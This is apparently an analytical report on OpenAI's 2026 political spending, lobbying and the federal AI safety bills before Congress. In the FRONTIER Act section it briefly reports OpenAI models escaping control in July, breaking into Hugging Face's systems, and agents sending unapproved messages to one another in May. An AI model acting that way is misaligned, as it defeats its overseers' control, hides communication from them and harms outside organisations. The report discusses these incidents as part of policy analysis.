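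#### Pressure from employees

OpenAI's own staff may have mattered more than Anthropic. In the spring, employees said they were disappointed that the company supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI dropped its support in the following weeks and endorsed the much stronger SB 315. One employee described a tense meeting in May where staff confronted Lehane about the company's political connections.

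This sequence fits the blueprint's date better than most commercial explanations do. The employees wanted the change on liability, but that doesn't prove they caused it. Illinois legislators and outside safety groups were also pressing OpenAI at the time, and Transformer does not report what Lehane told his colleagues when he made the decision.

Employees also raised the idea of slowing AI before OpenAI's policy team did. On 28 July, a group of 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amodei both signed, so Lehane could have taken the idea from inside OpenAI as easily as from its main competitor.

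#### Are executives' views a distraction?

In the *New Republic* article *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) objected to the attention that executives like Altman receive, arguing that it suits them if the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

An audit requirement binds a company whatever its motives, so Congress does not need to decide whether Altman or Amodei worries more about AI before writing one. Motives still matter for predicting what OpenAI will do when a bill becomes inconvenient. If the company mainly wants to override state laws, it will probably abandon a bill that leaves them in place, but if it mainly fears its own models, it might continue to support the bill.

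### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations can be true together. A company that expects a law has good reason to help write it, will usually prefer duties it can meet, and may hope to win the public's trust. Its leaders can also sincerely believe that their models are becoming dangerous. The explanations conflict only over which causes were necessary, particularly whether OpenAI would have changed its demands without political pressure.

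The events of spring 2026 cannot show whether politics caused the change, because Mythos alarmed developers and officials at the same time. The period from 2023 to 2025 is more useful because the technology and the politics moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's models became more capable while Washington became more hostile to regulation, and the company's demands became weaker. In Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), Lehane presented the voluntary approach as policy for the new administration. This strongly suggests that politics could outweigh OpenAI's expectations about AI.

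OpenAI's request in September 2026 is only modest evidence that it would have asked for the same law in a less favorable political climate. Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" on 14 September, and Lehane endorsed the outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act the next day. White House opposition no longer kept OpenAI from asking for binding rules once its models had broken into another company. But a Democratic victory in the House was likely by then, so OpenAI may have been willing to disappoint the president to please the next Congress.

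## Did OpenAI's political money and tactics match its new position?

OpenAI's conduct since June 2026 mostly fits its new position, but spending by the network of the super PAC Leading the Future often does not. OpenAI says it has never given money to a super PAC, and campaign finance filings list no such gift. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna did give $25 million to Leading the Future, whose network spent $8.2 million against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI later based its federal blueprint partly on that law.

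### Who pays for Leading the Future?

Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the launch of Leading the Future in August 2025, with more than $100 million promised. According to Fortune (2025), the group planned to support friendly candidates from both parties in national and state elections and to oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. Its model was Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections.

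Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, describes a network of several groups:

- Leading the Future collects most of the donations and passes money to the others.
- Think Big works in Democratic races and has spent $18.7 million on them.
- American Mission works in Republican races and has spent $16.3 million.
- Building the Future supports candidates who favor data centers. It began advertising in mid-October 2026 and has spent $2.5 million.
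- Build American AI is a nonprofit that campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors.

Almost all of Leading the Future's money came from four people. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on 12 September 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026. These gifts make up $75 million of the $75.8 million that the super PAC reported receiving through June 2026 (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). The Brockmans gave about a third of the total, and about half of the $50.3 million that NOTUS reported for 2025.

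In April 2026 the network announced that its groups had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PACs' filings account for about $81 million of that. The rest may include pledges or undisclosed donations to Build American AI.

FEC filings name the Brockmans as the donors of $25 million to the network, and nothing in the filings shows that OpenAI supplied the money. Some accounts do not clearly distinguish Brockman from his employer. Citation Needed credits an "AI company" with giving that amount, and Campaign Legal Center includes OpenAI in a list of companies and individuals that together funded the industry's political groups.

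### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for the US House of Representatives. In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to stop him. Think Big, part of the same network, spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of the $37.6 million the network spent on 50 races. Nearly all the rest supported other candidates, so Bores was essentially the only politician the network spent money to defeat.

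Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and criticized the tech industry. According to a Politico article that Encode republished, super PACs that favor strict AI rules had spent more than $18 million on advertisements for Bores. About $12 million of that came from Public First Action, a network with ties to Anthropic.

The campaign could not stop the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had already signed, and it replaced the law's author with a co-sponsor. Its main purpose was probably to warn other politicians. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the warning had failed and that Leading the Future had come out of the race "not a particularly imposing force". Calvin's group supports regulation, so he had reason to play down a defeat. But a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy also told Politico that it was unlikely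 to attack another candidate in the same way. The example might still frighten a legislator without $18 million in outside help.

In the month of the primary, OpenAI recommended that Congress build on Bores's law, while a network that the company's president had funded was trying to keep Bores out of Congress.

The super PAC Leading the Future and its ally Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025, and OpenAI's blueprint also called for preemption. The two sides therefore disagreed less about it than Stan's contrast between OpenAI's support for state laws and the super PAC's effort to override them suggests.

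Build American AI and OpenAI differed more clearly over audits. On 28 May 2026, Build American AI supported Illinois's SB 315 but criticized its requirement for outside audits. It warned that badly run audits could become "politicized or ineffective", Gizmodo reported. Five days later, OpenAI asked Congress in its blueprint to require yearly audits.

Transformer reported that Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act. In Transformer's view, the network's messages were moving toward OpenAI's position, but it was still funding candidates who opposed strict regulation. Andreessen Horowitz had long opposed state AI laws, so the network's two main funders now wanted different policies.

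### How separate is OpenAI from the network?

On 1 June, the day before the date on its blueprint, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company wrote that it had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and had no employee-funded PAC. It said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that it did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it.

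This account left out Lehane's part in setting up the network. He was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its partisan super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also believe he picked Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffat. When Transformer asked about this, neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied it. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted when the group was starting but was not currently involved. Lehane has said he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

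On 3 May, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, which is part of the Leading the Future network, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt with Moffat and Vlasto, not him. Leading the Future answered that no group in its network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions.

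Leamer may have meant Brockman when he referred to OpenAI. That would make his remark about funding consistent with the filings, but it would not show whether OpenAI or Brockman had a say in the decisions. Leamer was in a position to know how the network worked, but he gave no example of OpenAI changing a decision.

OpenAI also said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. That can be true even if the Brockmans' money reached the nonprofit, because they had funded Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI.

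In its June statement, OpenAI wrote that advocacy groups should not use "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots movement. Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X, which the watchdog group the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. Lehane told reporters that he was unhappy with some of the network's activities, so the company distanced itself from such tactics, but only after helping to start the network.

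### What has Brockman said about his donations?

In late December 2025, Brockman announced that he and his wife had begun making political contributions. He wrote that the government must work closely with the people building AI so that it is "developed responsibly at home" and the country stays competitive, according to Business Insider (2026). By May, he said he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions.

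The super PAC had expected another $25 million from the couple in the first quarter of 2026, but it never arrived. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". He felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction. The message became public only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported it. Stan (2026) summarized that report in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

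Brockman explained his reversal by citing the effect on OpenAI. He did not say in the quoted message that he had changed his mind about regulation or that the campaign against Bores had been wrong. Many employees disliked his donations, and seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports stricter safety rules. The group attributed Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. His message is consistent with this, though the group had an interest in taking some of the credit.

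Brockman has also supported safeguards publicly. He attended the White House meeting on 29 September where OpenAI signed the voluntary safety accord. The Business Index's *Greg Brockman's $25M and the Fight Over US AI Regulation* (2026) contrasted his signature on an AI safety accord with his funding of a group that resists state AI rules. But a person can favor voluntary safeguards and oppose state laws, which was roughly OpenAI's position in March 2025. The donation is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's newer request for binding rules, though signing a voluntary accord does not show that Brockman personally shares that goal.

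### Did the spending change after September?

Brockman had already stopped donating before September, so his giving did not change that month. The tracker lists no donation from either of the Brockmans after September 2025.

The network kept spending but mostly avoided close races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an Intercept investigation. That investigation, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The 5% figure covers both Leading the Future and its rival Public First.

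Observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Public anger over data centers and jobs explains the retreat better than OpenAI's request to Congress does, especially since the rival network, which favors regulation, also spent much less on congressional races than it had in the primaries.

Leading the Future's network did not retreat everywhere. Its new data center group helped American Mission spend $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than the network spent supporting anyone else. The race was the AI super PACs' largest bet of the general election, and they lost it (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) also found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races had backed losers.

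The public record of the network's money may also be incomplete. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules, and the super PAC did not respond to the Intercept's request for comment.

### What do OpenAI's lobbying filings show?

Lobbying is separate from election spending, and OpenAI funds it with its own money. Federal law requires the company to report its lobbying expenses every quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. PowerMap (2026), an unsigned website that draws on those reports, gives only a yearly total for 2024. For the first nine months of 2025, it gives $2.1 million. Subtracting the first-quarter figure in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) leaves about $1.5 million for the second and third quarters.

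The later figures come from three sources. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, the Revolving Door Project covers the first quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) covers the second quarter. For the third quarter, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, gives a combined total for three companies.

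| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying expenses |
|---|---|
| 2024, whole year | $1.76 million |
| January to March 2025 | $560,000 |
| April to September 2025 | About $1.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | $890,000 |
| January to March 2026 | $1.02 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.2 million |
| July to September 2026 | Part of about $7.5 million spent by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia |

OpenAI spent more than twice as much on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 as it had in early 2025. Anthropic, which had asked for stricter rules, spent more than OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026, so a large lobbying budget is poor evidence that a company opposes regulation.

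The three companies together spent 23% more in the third quarter of 2026, when Lehane made his request to Congress, than in the second. The combined total does not show whether OpenAI's own spending rose.

Some of the filings name particular bills. By mid-2024, reports from an outside firm working for OpenAI had named four, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*:

- the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act
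- the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act
- the CREATE AI Act
- the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act

Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, adds the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act and the NO FAKES Act of 2024. OpenAI's own report for the last quarter of 2025 names no bills. It lists broad subjects, such as artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. It also lists the four lobbyists and the offices they contacted, including both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments.

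The lobbying disclosure form has no field for the lobbyist's position, so a company would file the same report whether it lobbied for or against a bill. OpenAI's filing therefore can't confirm the Revolving Door Project's claim that the company spent its $1.02 million in early 2026 "to stymie regulation". Evidence of OpenAI's position has to come from other sources, such as Jason Kwon's 2024 letter about SB 1047. The letter mentioned OpenAI's support for a federal bill to widen access to research resources, which is the purpose of the CREATE AI Act.

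### Why did OpenAI subpoena its critics?

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the Midas Project and other nonprofits that had criticized it. The subpoenas were part of its defense against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who wanted to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. According to Encode, a sheriff's deputy delivered one to Calvin at home while he was having dinner with his wife.

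Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had asked for its documents about the company's governance and investors. Both denied that Musk was behind their work and saw the demands as an attempt to intimidate them.

Kwon replied publicly that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed its restructuring and whether they were coordinating with Musk. A defendant can reasonably ask this about an organization that has entered the dispute. But that justifies requesting records of funding and contacts with Musk much better than it justifies requesting messages about a state safety bill, which had no obvious connection to the lawsuit.

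Whatever OpenAI intended, such a demand is expensive for a very small nonprofit to answer and can discourage legislators and employees from speaking to the company's critics. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, had to decide how hard to push back against a company that Encode would be negotiating with for years. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late.

### Conduct after June 2026

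The best evidence for OpenAI's new position is its support for specific duties, including the outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act. It publicly backed audits even though a nonprofit in the network Brockman had funded was wary of them. Brockman's decision not to give the second $25 million is weaker evidence, because he made it privately and cited the company's image as his reason.

The network's continued support for candidates opposed to strict regulation suggests that the money did not match the new position. The Brockmans' gift had helped to pay for the network, and their decision to stop giving did not undo that. This counts against Brockman more than against OpenAI. The company itself can be criticized for a lack of candor in its June statement, which stressed its distance from Leading the Future without mentioning that Lehane had helped to set it up. The subpoenas came too early to show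 whether OpenAI has kept to its new position, but they give critics a reason to doubt its commitment to public accountability.

The records cannot show whether OpenAI's lobbyists argue for the same rules in private meetings as Lehane does in public, or who else has paid for Build American AI. OpenAI's next lobbying report, due in January 2027, will cover the lame-duck session but will not have to include the company's position on any bill.

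## What had Congress and the White House done by December 2026?

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor the White House had given OpenAI the binding federal law it had asked for in September. The House had a detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, which contained much of what OpenAI wanted but also included a provision it had argued against, a power to stop models. Senators had failed to agree on the text of their own bill, and President Trump had settled for a voluntary accord.

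Three proposals came closest to answering the request:

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | The same two, with four colleagues | Senators Thune and Cruz (Republicans) and Klobuchar (Democrat) |
| Main duties | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | The same, with more duties for larger developers | Designing products to prevent catastrophic risks |
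| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | The same fines, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Power to block some releases |
| State laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Overrides state AI laws |
| OpenAI's view | A "productive step forward" | Supports the outside reviews | Supported the talks |
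| Latest known status | Discussion draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act | In committee | Talks stalled, no text published |

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft at the start of June. It runs to 269 pages and also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

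The draft relies heavily on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that CAISI would license. An IVO would check whether a large developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. CAISI would leave NIST, become a regulator and receive $100 million a year.

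In a July analysis, Charlie Bullock called this the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He argued that it would add more to the laws of California, New York and Illinois than many commentators thought, because a federal agency could write detailed rules and enforce minimum standards. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, who need little more than "demonstrated competence". Auditors would then compete for business by making fewer demands on developers. CAISI could prevent this by setting rules on conflicts of interest and revoking the licenses of lenient auditors. California's law has a similar weakness, since Elon Musk's company xAI complies with it by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory terms.

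Bullock nevertheless concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because for three years it would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase, so courts would have to interpret it, and Bullock expects them to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. The precedent is a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling certain meat. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated their operations.

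On that reading, the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as parts of California's privacy rules. It might also override child safety laws for chatbots, if companies can comply with them only by changing how they train a model. Bullock worries even more about laws that states have not written yet. As AI becomes more dangerous, states may want stricter rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the draft would block them. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that a 2026 framework might remain in place for much longer.

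Some commentators reply that the draft would override only the three state laws on frontier safety and later laws like them. Bullock thinks this would be a very reasonable compromise if true, and suggests that the sponsors amend the text to make it clear. Trahan's office had also signaled that it might fix two other problems Bullock found: whistleblowers have weak protection, and a developer could hire an auditor, give it full access and then ignore its advice.

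Bullock is right about the wording, because a court could read the text more broadly than its sponsors intended. But the objection is to one clause that was easy to change, and the sponsors rewrote it within weeks.

### What would the FRONTIER Act require?

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and the draft's four other supporters introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Under the sponsors' final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

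- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and regularly send the government summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
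- A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate.

These rules depend on computing power and money, so they are not quite the "capability-based" rules that Lehane wanted and could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. The new under secretary of commerce who would run the system could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

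Developers that break these rules risk fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that withheld an incident report for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could sue.

#### Would it have caught OpenAI's incidents?

Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt, so the escape of OpenAI's models in July would probably have qualified. The bill covers only models "made available or used" in commerce. That seems to include research models under test, because developers would also have to say whether an incident involved internal use, though a developer might argue otherwise.

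The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in two days after its own alarm, so the rule might not have made it act any sooner. The rule could have mattered more in May, when an OpenAI team noticed the agents' unapproved messages to one another. The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether those messages would count as one. If they did, the government would have heard about them more than a month before the break-in.

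#### What happens when safeguards are inadequate?

An IVO would judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk much as SB 53 does.

If the IVO recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven more days to give its opinion. A developer that fails to reply can be fined. The bill sets no specific fine for a developer that replies but does too little, which is close to the gap Bullock found in the earlier draft. But the under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

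Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves developers to weigh the benefits and risks of a release themselves, even though they have a strong incentive to release. This is partly right, because no developer would need permission to release a model, but outsiders would review the largest developers' judgment.

The government could still step in during an emergency. If the commerce secretary found that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. The process would work as follows:

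1. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
3. The developer can ask for a hearing, in which the secretary has to justify the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after a new finding. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

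Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

For the imagined model that can break into hospital and power company networks, the IVO would report that the refusals fail within a day. The developer could still release the model unless the secretary intervened. The secretary could plausibly do so, because an attack on several hospitals might seriously injure more than 50 people, which is enough to count as catastrophic. But the bill would not require the secretary to act.

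Emergency orders would also protect developers, because the bill would make them the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could not repeat its June action against Anthropic's Fable 5 on that ground, though it might give a different reason.

#### Which state laws would it override?

The sponsors greatly narrowed the preemption. States could no longer impose new obligations on AI developers regarding catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws, such as negligence law, so Adam's Law would survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the sponsors are targeting.

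That is close to the exchange Bullock called reasonable, but the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit. ARI complains that the bill would permanently restrict states. The narrower wording removes most of Bullock's concern about child safety and privacy laws, but the missing end date makes the concern about outdated rules worse, because only Congress could fix the audits if they turned out to be useless in 2029.

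The timing is also a problem because the bill gives no later date for preemption. States would apparently lose these powers as soon as the president signed it, while large developers would have a year before they had to publish a framework or hire an auditor. The duty to retain an IVO would begin at least a year after the government licensed the first one. Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology feared this gap in OpenAI's blueprint. Courts might narrow it by ruling that the ban on "new" obligations spares laws already in force, but that would defeat the sponsors' stated purpose.

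#### Which parts did OpenAI endorse?

OpenAI supports "parts" of the bill, as CBS News put it. In September, Lehane endorsed the outside reviews but not the emergency orders, fines, incident reports or preemption.

OpenAI had asked for versions of the last three in June, so it would probably accept them. But the emergency orders would give the commerce secretary the kind of blocking power that the company's blueprint left out. Lehane's endorsement does not make clear whether OpenAI would accept this power, but it might, because the power is limited to emergencies and rules out improvised restrictions like the one on Fable 5.

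The bill also leaves out several things OpenAI wanted: compulsory government testing before release, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to notify an organization when a model has broken into its systems. It also provides no money for the under secretary's office, apart from fees that cover the cost of registering developers.

Trahan's office published a round-up of supporters' praise, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, within a week of the bill's introduction. The bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

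### Shutdowns and bans

The AI Kill Switch Act, which House members of both parties introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let federal officials order the shutdown of an AI system. Lehane did not mention the bill in his September post, and the standards he proposed there for slowing or stopping development would not have given officials that power.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As its title indicates, it would prohibit AI far more capable than people instead of regulating it. In all its requests, OpenAI assumes that companies will keep building more capable systems under rules, so it could hardly support this bill without abandoning its business plan.

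### Why did the Senate talks stall?

In September, a Senate bill looked like the most likely route to a law in 2026, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. Their draft would have created a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block a model it judged unsafe, and let the developer challenge that decision in federal court.

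Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would test the models. Skeptics such as Anthropic feared that companies would end up checking themselves. A duty of care would be a very different law depending on whether companies or the government ran the tests. The negotiators had also not settled how much power the government would have.

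Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on the most promising binding bill had stalled by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar both ruled out committee action before the elections. Cruz said that any markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, "would have to be during a lame duck". OpenAI and five other companies signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September.

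On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, released her own principles for an AI law, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). They matter more now because the senior Democrat on a committee normally becomes its chair when the party wins the Senate. OpenAI also wants federal testing, but Cantwell is much warier of preemption.

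### Would Trump sign a safety law?

Trump spoke more favourably of safeguards during the autumn, but not of strict laws. He called the alarm about AI a "hoax" on 14 September, then presided over the voluntary accord two weeks later. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

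In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

These statements are consistent if Trump accepts modest safeguards and rejects demanding ones, but they do not show which safeguards he would consider too demanding. Audits and incident reports might count as guardrails, while a general power to block releases, as in the Senate draft, looks much more like robust regulation.

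Trump has wanted since 2025 to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard, so preemption is probably what would make a safety law most attractive to him. He would have little reason to sign a bill without it. But preemption is also what many Democrats like least, and a bill with broad preemption might not get enough of their votes to pass Congress. The FRONTIER Act is an attempt at compromise, but its emergency provisions create another difficulty because they would limit the president's freedom to restrict a dangerous model.

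House Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controlled which bills reached the House floor, was another obstacle in the outgoing Congress. In September, he told CNN that he wanted a "partnership" with AI companies, according to Gold and Wu.

### The elections and OpenAI's "speed limits"

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take control in January. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, although any bill would still need Trump's signature. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

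OpenAI had prepared for this result. Two days before the vote, Lehane described a campaign to begin in the lame-duck session, which opened on 9 November. Its main safety proposal was "speed limits", which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *OpenAI's post-election power play*, described as new ideas for mandatory safeguards on the most powerful systems. The limits were meant to keep people in control of AI, and OpenAI also planned a more aggressive effort to persuade Congress. Lehane promised that OpenAI would talk "more and more about the concept".

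The phrase "speed limits" suggests a stricter request than the one in September, because police enforce road speed limits on every driver, whereas Lehane's earlier "safety bars" for slowing or stopping had no enforcer. But he did not explain in the announcement what the limits would measure, who would set them, or what would happen to a company that exceeded them. A limit on computing power would slow development directly, while a rule that a company must pass a safety test before its next training run would slow only those that fail. Without such details, "speed limits" could describe either a major new demand or the existing one.

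The rest of the campaign had less to do with safety. OpenAI planned to offer communities more say over data centers, which it wanted to rename "AI compute campuses", and to propose help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. VandeHei and Allen reported that some of the proposals were repackaged and that they were aimed partly at 2028 presidential candidates, which suggests that OpenAI did not expect to achieve the campaign's goals in December.

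The lame-duck session could still produce bipartisan laws. On 3 December Trump signed a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce welcomed in *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). The committee also had the FRONTIER Act before it, but that bill was less than five months old, whereas the committee's Republicans had worked on permits throughout the two-year Congress.

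As of 6 December, there were no reports of a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act or a Senate safety bill. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before the new Congress is sworn in on 3 January.
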